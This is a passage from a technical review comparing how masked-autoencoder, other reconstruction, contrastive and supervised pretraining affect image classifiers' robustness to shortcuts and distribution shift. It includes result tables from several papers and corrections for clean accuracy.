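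The expected advantage is narrower for finished classifiers. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, any form of pretraining should add very little effective robustness, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that none of 55 pretrained models gained more than 1.8 points. Pretraining could help more on sketches, renditions and slides from an unseen hospital, because the labelled images did not cover such inputs. How much reconstruction pretraining helps there should also depend on how long the labelled training lasts, since each further step gives the labelled data more influence over the weights. This is consistent with the loss of robustness that Andreassen and colleagues observed late in fine-tuning.

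## Experiments with a planted shortcut

In natural photographs, nobody knows in advance which features will stop predicting the label after a shift. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut. They build training images in which a feature they choose correlates with the label, then test on images without that correlation. Shi and colleagues used this method to test their input-driven argument, comparing reconstruction, contrastive and supervised training.

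### One backbone, two heads

Four of the eight methods are autoencoders, which compress an image into one vector and rebuild the image from it. The plain autoencoder minimises only the reconstruction error. The variational autoencoder (VAE) turns each image into a range of possible vectors, and an extra term in its loss keeps these ranges close to a standard normal distribution. The β-VAE multiplies that term by a constant. The importance-weighted autoencoder (IWAE) draws several vectors from the range and gives more weight to those that account better for the image. None of the four hides part of the image. The other methods are SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam (a simpler relative of BYOL) and ordinary supervised learning.

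Each backbone was trained on images that contained the shortcut, and only the supervised one used labels. All eight methods used the same random crops and, on most datasets, the same colour changes and blurring. Using the same alterations removes part of the confound they introduce, although only the contrastive-type methods train the network to ignore them.

Shi and colleagues then froze each backbone and fitted two linear heads on it. The ordinary head learned from labelled images with the shortcut, as it would in practice. The retrained head learned from a small set of labelled images from after the shift. They define

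head bias = shifted accuracy with the retrained head − shifted accuracy with the ordinary head.

The paper's main accuracy figure comes from the retrained head, which tests the features alone. But someone who trains a classifier on the biased images gets the ordinary head. The paper's results tables don't list that head's accuracy, which equals the retrained-head accuracy minus the head bias.

### Digits, photographs and sprites

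The first dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image. In the training images every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with an aeroplane, so either half is enough to get the label right. In the shifted images the pairing is random. The digit is the easy feature and the photograph is the hard one. Retrained heads recovered the digit from at least 97.7% of the shifted images, so every method had stored it.

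The second dataset, CdSprites, consists of simple drawn shapes. In the training images, each shape has its own colour (ovals are purple, hearts cyan and squares white), and in the shifted images the colours are random. Shape is the hard feature, and guessing it at random is right a third of the time.

The table gives percent accuracy on the hard feature in shifted images, averaged over the methods in each group and over five training runs. The last column is calculated from the paper's tables.

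| Hard feature | Training | Retrained head | Head bias | Ordinary head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (chance 50%) | Contrastive | 86.1 | 34.8 | 51.3 |
| | Autoencoders | 79.9 | 29.3 | 50.6 |
| | Supervised | 51.5 | 0.8 | 50.7 |
| Shape (chance 33.3%) | Contrastive | 82.7 | 49.3 | 33.4 |
| | Autoencoders | 52.5 | 19.1 | 33.4 |
| | Supervised | 44.0 | 10.7 | 33.3 |

With retrained heads, the MNIST-CIFAR results support the input-driven argument. A linear head could recover almost nothing about the photograph from the supervised backbone's features, but it could classify four in five photographs correctly from the autoencoders' features. Digit and vehicle always appear together in the training images, but the vehicles vary within each class, unlike the shapes in the colour-and-shape example.

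With ordinary heads, the difference disappears. All three groups score within about a point of chance on both datasets, as expected from the colour-and-shape example. Robinson and others concluded in 2021 that contrastive methods cannot avoid shortcuts. Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the head, which Robinson and others did not retrain on shifted data.

The autoencoders' advantage also depends on how reliable the shortcut is, and most shortcuts in real data have exceptions. Both sets of figures come from training images in which the shortcut never fails. Shi and colleagues repeated the sprite experiment with weaker correlations between colour and shape, of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Retrained heads on the supervised and contrastive backbones then recovered the shape perfectly, while those on the autoencoders stayed at around 50% at all three correlations. So the autoencoders beat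 supervised learning by 8.5 points when colour always predicted shape, but lost by about 50 points at the weaker correlations.

The autoencoders still had trouble with shape when the shortcut was weak, so the shortcut can't be the cause. The variance objection fits better, because changing a small sprite from an oval to a square affects only the pixels near its edge, while changing its colour or position affects many more. The three autoencoders in this experiment also differed a good deal, from 46.1% for the plain one to 58.9% for the IWAE.

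### Tissue slides and satellite images

Shi and colleagues also used two WILDS datasets, where the shift is real and no shortcut was planted. On Camelyon17 (tumour detection, with test slides from a new hospital) and FMoW (land use in satellite images, with later test images), they trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network much larger than the four-layer one they used for the digits and photographs. They retrained the head on a tenth of the shifted test images and tested it on the other nine tenths.

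The Camelyon17 figures are average accuracy, and the FMoW figures are accuracy in the worst region. Clean accuracy and ordinary-head accuracy are again calculated from the published tables. Shift sensitivity, the paper's own measure, is clean accuracy with the ordinary head minus shifted accuracy with the retrained head.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Retrained head | Ordinary head | Shift sensitivity |
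|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Contrastive | 91.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 1.6 |
| | Autoencoders | 86.7 | 86.9 | 55.2 | −0.2 |
| | Supervised | 90.3 | 86.8 | 79.4 | 3.5 |
| FMoW | Contrastive | 38.7 | 29.6 | 22.3 | 9.1 |
| | Autoencoders | 27.8 | 22.8 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| | Supervised | 73.3 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 37.7 |

On Camelyon17 the autoencoders match supervised learning when labelled slides from the new hospital are available. Without those labels they fall about 24 points behind on average. With an ordinary head the plain autoencoder reaches 71.7%, while the VAE, IWAE and β-VAE reach 49% to 51%, which is chance. A likely reason is that slides from different hospitals differ in colour and these three autoencoders store colour prominently, so a boundary fitted on the old hospitals leaves nearly all the new slides on one side. A few labelled slides from the new hospital would then be enough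 to move the boundary.

On FMoW, the autoencoders are the worst-performing group of methods with either head. Supervised learning beats them by about 13 points with both heads, and it beats the contrastive methods by about six.

Even so, the paper's claim that unsupervised methods are more robust is based partly on their much lower shift sensitivity on FMoW. As with the plain drop, a method can score well on this measure because its clean accuracy is low. The autoencoders lose only 5.0 points because they start at 27.8%, while supervised learning loses 37.7 points and is still the most accurate method after the shift. Shi and colleagues argue that a small drop is useful in itself, since clean accuracy then gives a fair idea of accuracy in use. That is reasonable, but an engineer choosing a classifier for new satellite images would still take the supervised one.

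Shift sensitivity also leaves out the head's contribution by design. Shi and colleagues split the plain drop in accuracy into two parts:

clean accuracy − shifted accuracy, both with the ordinary head = head bias + shift sensitivity.

On Camelyon17 the plain drop is 31.5 points for the autoencoders, 10.9 for supervised learning and 10.4 for the contrastive methods. With the head bias removed, the autoencoders have the smallest drop of the three groups instead of the largest. The paper calls the plain drop "effective robustness" and credits the term to Taori and colleagues, who use it for the distance from the line that ordinary models follow. This study's figures for effective robustness are therefore not comparable with those in the ImageNet literature.

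### A correlation between domain and label

Researchers cannot control the shortcut in real datasets, and artificial datasets look nothing like real tasks. As a compromise, Shi and colleagues left images out of the two WILDS training sets until the source of an image predicted its label. In the strongest version for Camelyon17, every slide from two of the training hospitals is benign and every slide from the third is malignant, so a network can do well by recognising the hospital. For FMoW, they tied each continent to a group of categories. For example, they kept wind farms and ports from Asia, and barns and fire stations from Europe. They did not change the shifted test images, and they kept each training set the same size at every strength of the shortcut.

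| Dataset | Training | Half strength: retrained head | Half strength: ordinary head | Full strength: retrained head | Full strength: ordinary head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Contrastive | 85.7 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 76.8 |
| | Autoencoders | 86.3 | 65.6 | 83.1 | 65.1 |
| | Supervised | 81.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 67.5 |
| FMoW | Contrastive | 30.0 | 23.3 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
| | Autoencoders | 20.5 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 14.9 |
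| | Supervised | 32.3 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 20.4 |

The study's best evidence for reconstruction on realistic images comes from Camelyon17 with retrained heads. As the injected link between hospital and label grew from half to full strength, accuracy fell about eight points for the supervised backbone and about three for the autoencoders, leaving the autoencoders almost ten points ahead. Supervised accuracy varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation of six points), but the direction of the result matches MNIST-CIFAR. The supervised network, which could get the label from the hospital, learned less about tumours than the networks that had to reconstruct the tissue.

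With ordinary heads and the shortcut at full strength, the contrastive methods score highest, and the autoencoders score about the same as supervised learning or slightly lower. Results for individual autoencoders are erratic. With an ordinary head, the IWAE scores 49.0% on the original Camelyon17 and 77.0% on the version with the full shortcut, while the plain autoencoder drops from 71.7% to 40.6%. Planting a shortcut should not improve a classifier by 28 points, so any single autoencoder's ordinary-head score on this dataset deserves little weight. The autoencoders share a large head bias, of 18 to 32 points on average in the three versions, compared with 3 to 7 for supervised learning.

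On FMoW, the full shortcut removes most of the supervised lead over the contrastive methods, but the autoencoders remain last. Supervised learning's shift sensitivity nominally improves from 37.7 on the original data to 12.3, even though its accuracy on shifted data falls by ten points. Shi and colleagues attribute this drop in sensitivity to lower clean accuracy on the reduced training set.

All the WILDS figures are somewhat optimistic. Following the benchmark's rules, the team used a separate set of shifted images to pick each method's settings and decide when to stop training, so every method benefited indirectly from shifted data, even with the ordinary head.

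### Masked autoencoders and shortcuts in ImageNet

The weak results on sprites and satellite images may not carry over to an MAE. An MAE keeps a vector for every patch, whereas these autoencoders compress the whole image into a single vector of 128 to 1,024 numbers. It also has to infer hidden content, which in theory makes it focus less on high-variance detail. The problem with the head should remain, since it comes from the labelled images, not from how the backbone was trained.

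A suitable test exists but has not included an MAE. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, in which a model must tell city cars from country cars in composite images. Each image shows a car on a background with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the second object, independently of the background. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary supervision reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the training mix but only 28.4% when neither cue matched, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues ran UrbanCars only on a ResNet-50.

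Two of their findings still bear on pretraining. When they retrained only the last layer, using labels for both shortcuts, the drop was still 45.2 points. So a supervised backbone can lose much of the real feature even when the shortcut has exceptions, a less favourable result than in the sprite experiments. They also found that CutMix, which He and colleagues used to fine-tune their MAE, increased the drop caused by a mismatched background from 15.3 to 45.0 points but reduced the drop caused by a mismatched object. The recipe for the labelled step can therefore change which shortcuts a classifier relies on, whatever the pretraining.

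The evidence for MAEs concerns shortcuts that were already in ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that many training images of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, while the validation images of cartons have none. They pasted a similar transparent watermark over every validation image and checked whether accuracy fell over all classes and rose on cartons. A rise on cartons would show that the classifier takes the watermark as a sign of a carton. They also measured how much accuracy fell when style transfer replaced an image's textures, and when an object was moved from a background typical of its own class to one from a random class.

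| Network | Clean accuracy | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | New texture | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 81.1 | −6.7 | +26 | −62.6 | −5.4 |
| ViT-B, MAE, fine-tuned | 83.7 | −4.6 | +24 | −65.2 | −4.5 |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, linear probe | 76.7 | −16.0 | +22 | −63.4 | −7.8 |
| ViT-L, supervised | 79.7 | −6.1 | +34 | −61.4 | −6.5 |
| ViT-L, MAE, fine-tuned | 86.0 | −4.4 | +22 | −62.5 | −3.5 |

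The MAE learned the carton shortcut too. Its pretraining had no labels, so it must have connected the watermark with the word "carton" during fine-tuning, from the same labelled images that taught the supervised networks the shortcut. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule for a bias inside the labelled data. The differences on cartons are small. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the gap between +26 and +24 is one image and the gap between +34 and +22 is six. The still larger ViT-H, pretrained as an MAE, gained 30 points.

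Over all classes, the MAE loses less accuracy than the supervised network when the watermark is added or the background is replaced with a random one. Its higher accuracy on clean images would explain some of this difference even if it were no more robust. The ViT-L comparison favors the MAE further, because this supervised ViT-L is about three points less accurate than the one He and colleagues trained for their own comparison.

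Li and colleagues count texture as a shortcut on which the MAE does worse, since its accuracy drops more on restyled images. The drop is larger only because the MAE's clean accuracy is higher. Subtracting the drop from clean accuracy gives 18.5% on the restyled images for both ViT-B networks. For ViT-L, it gives 23.5% for the MAE and 18.2% for the supervised network.

MoCo v3 looks much weaker than the MAE on watermarks and backgrounds, but the two models were also trained on labels differently. Li and colleagues tested SWAG, a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, with both a linear probe and full fine-tuning. With a ViT-B, its drop from a random background was 10.4 points under the linear probe and 4.4 after fine-tuning. That 6-point difference comes from the labelled step alone, and a difference of that size could account for the whole gap between MoCo v3 and the MAE on backgrounds.

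A more recent comparison ranks the MAE last. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used the boxes that human annotators drew around the main object in ImageNet's validation images. They deleted one of the 196 patches at a time from each image and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. They divided the average fall for patches outside the box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio of 0 means that the surroundings do not matter, and a ratio of 1 means that they matter as much as the object.

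They applied this to three ViT-B networks. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the ratio was 0.33 for DINO, 0.54 for the supervised network and 0.61 for the MAE. On 12,458 images that at least one of them got wrong, the ratios were much closer together, at 0.44, 0.51 and 0.49 respectively. Kang and colleagues conclude that DINO may be the most robust of the three.

Their figures do not contradict the smaller background drop that Li and colleagues measured. A network can use the surroundings and still classify correctly when they change, and some surroundings are part of what the label describes, such as the rest of a rapeseed field when the box covers only a few plants. The method may also overstate the MAE's reliance on the background. The MAE was pretrained with 147 of its 196 patches missing, so removing any one patch, inside the box or outside, may change its output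 very little. If most of these changes are small and similar in size, the ratio moves towards 1 even without any special reliance on the background.

The ranking also changes in the classes where context matters most. Kang and colleagues computed a second ratio, dividing the influence of the most influential patch outside the box by that of the most influential patch inside it. Among correctly classified images, this ratio was highest for ping-pong balls, ice-hockey pucks and space bars, which are often tiny in the picture. The MAE had the lowest ratio in all three classes. For ping-pong balls, the ratio was 3.18 for the MAE, 3.35 for the supervised network and 4.83 for DINO.

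## Masked autoencoders on the shifted ImageNet test sets

ImageNet's shifted test sets change many things about a photograph at once, whereas the watermark and background tests that Li and colleagues ran change one thing at a time. Developers of masked autoencoders usually publish results on the shifted sets. In 2021, Kaiming He and colleagues tested their fine-tuned MAE classifiers on four of them without further training.

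### MAE against supervised training at three sizes

For comparison, He et al. trained vision transformers of the same three sizes from random weights, using labels only. They trained both groups of networks on ImageNet alone. All figures are percentages except mCE, where lower is better.

| Size | Training | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MAE, fine-tuned | 83.6 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
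| | Supervised | 82.3 | 45.8 | 27.2 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| ViT-L | MAE, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 45.3 |
| | Supervised | 82.6 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 50.9 | 37.5 |
| ViT-H | MAE, fine-tuned | 86.9 | 33.8 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 49.6 |
| | Supervised | 83.1 | 41.3 | 33.1 | 50.3 | 38.0 |

At the largest size, the MAE does better than its supervised counterpart on every shifted test set, with leads of 35.1 points on ImageNet-A, 14.1 on ImageNet-R and 11.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. At the smallest size, ViT-B, the MAE does better on ImageNet-A but worse on corruptions, renditions and sketches, even though its clean accuracy is 1.3 points higher.

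He and colleagues conclude that supervised training performs much worse, citing ViT-H on ImageNet-A, the widest gap in the table. The ViT-B results do not support so general a conclusion. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on larger images (448 by 448 pixels), clean accuracy rose to 87.8% and accuracy improved on the three photograph and drawing sets, but mCE worsened from 33.8 to 36.8.

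### Correcting for clean accuracy

Effective robustness needs a line fitted to many ordinary models, and He et al. did not fit one. A rough substitute starts from the supervised network of the same size and estimates how much its shifted accuracy would rise if its clean accuracy matched the MAE's. The simplest assumption is a slope of 1 on the logit scale, so that any gain in the logit of clean accuracy carries over in full to the shifted set:

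logit(predicted) = logit(supervised shifted) + logit(MAE clean) − logit(supervised clean).

On clean ImageNet, the ViT-H MAE scored 86.9% and the supervised ViT-H scored 83.1%. Their logits are 1.892 and 1.593, a gain of 0.299. The supervised network scored 50.3% on ImageNet-R, which is a logit of 0.012. Adding the gain gives 0.311, so the MAE's clean accuracy predicts 57.7% on ImageNet-R. It scored 64.4%, 6.7 points higher. For ViT-B, the gain is only 0.092, which predicts 51.7%, and the MAE scored 48.3%, 3.4 points lower.

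The same calculation for all three accuracy sets gives these differences between the MAE's actual and predicted accuracy, in points:

| Size | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | −3.4 | −3.2 | +6.8 |
| ViT-L | +2.8 | +1.8 | +22.1 |
| ViT-H | +6.7 | +4.3 | +28.2 |

On renditions and sketches, clean accuracy accounts for more than half of the ViT-H MAE's lead. Adjusting for clean accuracy widens the ViT-B MAE's deficit, and no positive slope would remove it, because this model has higher clean accuracy but lower shifted accuracy than the supervised network.

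The results for the larger models depend more on the slope. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced the convolutional network ConvNeXt, reports enough results for a rough estimate of it. A ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-T and a ConvNeXt-B, all trained with ImageNet labels only, lie nearly on a straight line, with a slope of about 1.3 for ImageNet-R and 1.4 for ImageNet-Sketch. With those slopes, the ViT-H's advantage over its predicted accuracy shrinks to 4.5 points on renditions and 1.4 on sketches. The ViT-L ends up one point ahead on renditions and slightly behind on sketches. Three networks are a poor reference set, but they suggest that a slope of 1 overstates the MAE's advantage.

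The correction for ImageNet-R is also weak because it should use clean accuracy on that set's 200 classes, which He and colleagues do not report. The logit gap between the MAE and the supervised network could be larger or smaller on those classes than on all 1,000. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so the MAE's smaller advantage there is more reliable.

A slope of 1 is wrong for ImageNet-A. Its images were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, which makes accuracy on the set rise by at least eight points for each point of clean accuracy. At eight points, the MAE's higher clean accuracy alone would give it a lead over the supervised networks of 10.4 points at ViT-B, 26.4 at ViT-L and 30.4 at ViT-H. The actual leads are 8.7, 27.5 and 35.1. Most of the MAE's lead on ImageNet-A, its most impressive result, therefore follows from its clean accuracy and the way the test set was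 built. The supervised networks improve at a similar rate, gaining 5.9 points on ImageNet-A for 0.8 points of clean accuracy between ViT-B and ViT-H.

Because mCE is a ratio of error rates, it needs a different check. If errors on corrupted images fell in proportion to errors on clean ones, the supervised ViT-H's mCE of 41.3 would drop to 32.0 at the MAE's clean accuracy. The MAE scored 33.8, which is slightly worse. The gap is larger for ViT-L, where the MAE scored 41.8 against a predicted 34.3, and for ViT-B, where it scored 51.7 against 42.4. By this crude measure, reconstruction pretraining gave no extra robustness to corruptions at any model size.

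### How strong was the supervised baseline?

The MAE's lead grows with size partly because the supervised networks hardly improve. Going from 86 million to 632 million parameters raised their clean accuracy by 0.8 points and left ImageNet-R accuracy at about 50%. He and colleagues report that training large transformers on ImageNet's labels alone was unstable, that existing recipes often failed completely, and that they had to write their own. Their recipe keeps a running average of the weights during training. Without this averaging, the ViT-H reached only 80.9% clean accuracy and showed signs of overfitting. They did not use it for the MAE.

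The two recipes use the same image alterations but different weight decay, which penalises large weights. It was 0.3 for the supervised networks and 0.05 for fine-tuning the MAEs. The MAEs also made 1,600 passes through ImageNet without labels before their shorter labelled training. The comparison therefore tests whether reconstruction pretraining helps when only ImageNet is available, and for large networks it clearly does. The comparison does not cover supervised pretraining on a larger dataset or contrastive methods.

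He et al. also compare the MAE with the previous best result on each test set. Those results came from specialised systems with other designs, and He et al. call this a comparison between whole systems. The ViT-H beats the earlier results by wide margins. The ViT-B is level with the previous best on ImageNet-A (35.9% against 35.8%) and behind on the other three sets.

Comparing networks that happen to have the same clean accuracy avoids any assumption about slopes. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* supplies two such pairs.

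| Network | Training data | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-B | ImageNet | 83.6 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | ImageNet | 83.8 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 51.3 | 38.2 |
| MAE ViT-H, larger images | ImageNet | 87.8 | 36.8 | 76.7 | 66.5 | 50.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL, supervised, larger images | ImageNet-22K, then ImageNet | 87.8 | 38.8 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 55.0 |

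ConvNeXt-B has 89 million parameters, about as many as a ViT-B, and does better than the ViT-B MAE on all four sets. Among the largest models, the MAE is ahead on ImageNet-A and corruptions, while ConvNeXt-XL is ahead by 1.7 points on renditions and 4.1 on sketches. But ConvNeXt-XL was also trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger labelled dataset that may well include more varied styles. The MAE reached the same clean accuracy without it. Architecture and image size also differ (384 pixels against 448), so neither pair isolates the effect of pretraining.

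### Against contrastive pretraining

*MultiMAE* (2022) compares fine-tuned ViT-Bs from several pretraining methods in a table. MultiMAE extends MAE by reconstructing depth and semantic maps as well as colour images, but the networks received only colour images in these tests.

| Pretraining | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 81.8 | 49.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 | 31.4 |
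| DINO | 83.1 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 82.8 | 46.2 | 33.2 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| MAE | 83.3 | 51.6 | 35.1 | 49.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiMAE | 83.3 | 49.1 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 37.1 |

The MAE, DINO and MoCo v3 are almost level on renditions and sketches, and their differences on ImageNet-A are roughly what we would expect from their clean accuracies. The only large difference is on corruptions, where the MAE's mCE is about six points worse than that of the two contrastive-type methods, and worse even than the supervised network's. The blurring and recolouring in the contrastive recipes could explain this gap. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* describes a fine-tuned MAE as strongly robust to the same corruptions and weak on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but this compares test sets and does not show how the MAE ranks against other networks.

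The MAE's lead on ImageNet-R depends heavily on the choice of supervised baseline. The supervised network in the table has a clean accuracy of 81.8% and scores 43.5% on ImageNet-R. The supervised ViT-B of He and colleagues is only half a point better on clean images, yet it scores 49.4% on ImageNet-R. The MAE leads the weaker network by almost six points on ImageNet-R but has no lead over the stronger one.

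Comparisons of pretraining methods rarely keep the data, network size and fine-tuning recipe all the same. Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022) came close in *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations*. They pretrained a ViT-L with SimCLR, with an MAE and with CAN, their own combination of the two. Each was trained on JFT-300M, a set of around 300 million varied, unfiltered images, for as many steps as 5,000 passes through ImageNet. They then fine-tuned all three networks on ImageNet with identical settings.

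CAN takes two altered views of each image, hides half the patches in each and adds random noise to the visible ones. Its loss is a weighted sum of a contrastive loss, the MAE's pixel error on the hidden patches and the squared error in predicting the added noise.

Clean accuracy after fine-tuning was 86.1% for CAN, 85.5% for SimCLR and 85.4% for the MAE. Mishra and colleagues also tested the networks on shifted sets including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. They show the results in charts and write that CAN beats both others in "nearly all cases", whether pretraining used JFT-300M or ImageNet. Part of that lead follows from CAN's higher clean accuracy. With a logit slope of 1, CAN's 0.7-point lead over the MAE in clean accuracy corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points on a shifted set where accuracy is near 50%.

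SimCLR and the MAE have nearly the same clean accuracy here, so any difference between them on shifted images would be informative, but Mishra and colleagues do not discuss one. Their MAE may also have been weaker than it could have been. Its training became unstable after about 500,000 steps, so they cut the step size by three quarters. They list recolouring, greyscale and blur among the MAE's settings, but also write that they followed the settings of He and colleagues, who only cropped. If the list is right, these alterations probably hurt, since He et al. found that adding colour changes lowered fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 84.3%. When Mishra and colleagues pretrained their version of the MAE on ImageNet, it reached 83.7% after fine-tuning, against 84.9% in the original paper.

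Other methods that combine masking with matching views have also been reported to be more robust than the MAE. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) introduced MSN, which hides patches in one view and trains the network to match that view's features to those of another, with no pixel target. Its fine-tuned ViT-B matched or beat the MAE's on all four of the test sets that He et al. used. *Siamese Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Vision Representation Learning* (2022) reports that its method leads the MAE by 6.1 points on average. Both results come from the developers of the competing methods, who had less reason to tune the MAE than their own networks.

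### Other ways of damaging the image

Networks can also be pretrained to restore images corrupted in ways other than hiding patches, and *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) compares several. Its method, MFM, splits an image into slow changes across the picture (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), removes one or the other at random, and trains the network to predict what is missing. The alternatives are removing blur, removing noise, and super-resolution, which restores an image that was shrunk to an eighth of its width and height and then enlarged again. Every ViT-B except the supervised one had 300 passes of pretraining and then full fine-tuning.

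| Pretraining | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 81.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| MAE | 82.9 | 52.3 | 31.5 | 48.3 | 33.8 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4 | 46.3 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| Removing blur | 81.7 | 49.2 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 33.2 |
| Removing noise | 82.7 | 47.8 | 30.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| MFM | 83.1 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 48.6 | 34.8 |

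Every form of reconstruction improves on this supervised network on renditions and sketches. The deblurring network does so despite slightly lower clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot explain the improvement. The MAE is the worst of the six on corruptions and was also the easiest to fool with small pixel changes designed to mislead it. The super-resolution network does best on corruptions, renditions and sketches, although its clean accuracy is half a point below the MAE's. The choice of reconstruction task therefore seems to affect robustness. However, ImageNet-C includes noise and blur, so pretraining on similar damage could directly improve results on that test set.

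The supervised ViT-B of He and colleagues, which has 82.3% clean accuracy, beat all six networks in this table on mCE (45.8), ImageNet-R (49.4%) and ImageNet-Sketch (35.6%). A good supervised recipe can thus match or beat the gain from any of these reconstruction tasks at this model size. The exception is ImageNet-A, where most of the reconstruction networks score higher.

The advantage of masked pixel prediction also disappears in a convolutional network. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* reports results for a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimMIM, another method that hides patches and predicts their raw pixels. Its mCE on ImageNet-C was 77.0, the same as for a supervised ResNet-50. It was about one point worse on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and 0.4 points worse on clean images. The paper's own method, masked frequency modeling, beat the supervised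 ResNet-50 by 0.9 to 2.8 points on all four shifted sets and by 0.4 points on clean images.

The variants *SupMAE* (2022) and *AEMIM* (2024) keep the pixel target. SupMAE adds a classification loss during pretraining, and AEMIM adds deliberately misleading images. Both report a single robustness score, the average of 100 minus mCE and the accuracies on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. SupMAE's ViT-B scores 43.6, 1.8 more than MAE and 4.2 more than DeiT, a widely used supervised ViT. AEMIM's ViT-B beats the best MAE by 0.7 after 300 passes of pretraining and by 2.2 after 800.

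These gains are small beside the differences between supervised recipes. In the original MAE results, the MAE ViT-B scores 41.8 and the supervised ViT-B scores 41.6. The two are tied on this average because the MAE's lead on ImageNet-A, much of which comes from its higher clean accuracy, cancels out its deficit on corruptions. The supervised ConvNeXt-B scores about 45, more than either ViT-B.

Kong and colleagues varied patch size as well as masking ratio. Under a linear probe, the usual 16-pixel patches gave the best accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Their theory predicts this, because very small and very large patches should both push the network towards low-level features.

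### Predicting features instead of pixels

A masked model can also predict another network's description of a hidden patch instead of its pixels. The original BEiT used a tokenizer, a separate network that assigns each patch one of a fixed set of codes, and trained the ViT to predict the codes of the hidden patches. He and colleagues also trained their MAE to predict these codes. After fine-tuning, its clean accuracy at all three sizes was within 0.2 points of the version that predicts normalised pixels, a difference they called statistically insignificant. They did not test the version that predicts codes on the shifted sets. The tokenizer came from DALL-E, an image generator, and its codes describe what a patch looks like.

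*BEiT v2* (2022) uses codes that carry far more information about objects. Its tokenizer learns to assign each patch one of 8,192 codes so that a small decoder can rebuild the features that CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, computes for that patch. Patches showing eyes, for example, tend to share a code, whether the eyes belong to a person, a dog or a fish. Pretraining hides blocks of patches covering about 40% of the image and trains the ViT to predict their codes.

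The result is a large gain on every shifted set in the comparison. The table gives BEiT v2's accuracy, with its lead in points over the MAE of the same size in brackets:

| Size | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 54.4 (+18.5) | 61.0 (+12.7) | 45.6 (+11.1) |
| ViT-L | 69.0 (+11.9) | 69.9 (+10.0) | 53.5 (+8.2) |

Higher clean accuracy explains only part of BEiT v2's lead over MAE on ImageNet-R. At ViT-B, BEiT v2 reached between 85.0% and 86.5% on clean images, depending on how long it was pretrained and whether it also learned from the labels of a larger version of ImageNet. If the logit of ImageNet-R accuracy rises one-for-one with the logit of clean accuracy, MAE's results predict 54.0% on ImageNet-R for a model with 86.5% clean accuracy, but BEiT v2 scored 61.0%.

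The rest probably comes from CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. BEiT v2 pretrains on ImageNet's pictures, but its targets bring in knowledge from CLIP's far larger and more varied data. *BEiT v2* includes a control that replaces CLIP with DINO, a network trained only on ImageNet. The control reached 84.4% clean accuracy after 300 passes, against 85.0% with CLIP. But the paper doesn't report the control's accuracy on the shifted test sets, so its results cannot separate the effect of predicting features from that of CLIP's data.

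*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) offers further evidence that a network can gain robustness by learning to reproduce another network's features. Its method, Proteus, trains a network to reproduce the features of DINOv2 using only ImageNet's 1.2 million images. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, was trained on 142 million images. With a linear probe, the DINOv2 ViT-B scored 83.4% on clean images, 63.9% on ImageNet-R and 50.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the Proteus ViT-B scored 84.9%, 63.4% and 51.0%. The fine-tuned MAE of the same size has similar clean accuracy (83.6%) but scores 48.3% on ImageNet-R and 34.5% on ImageNet-Sketch.

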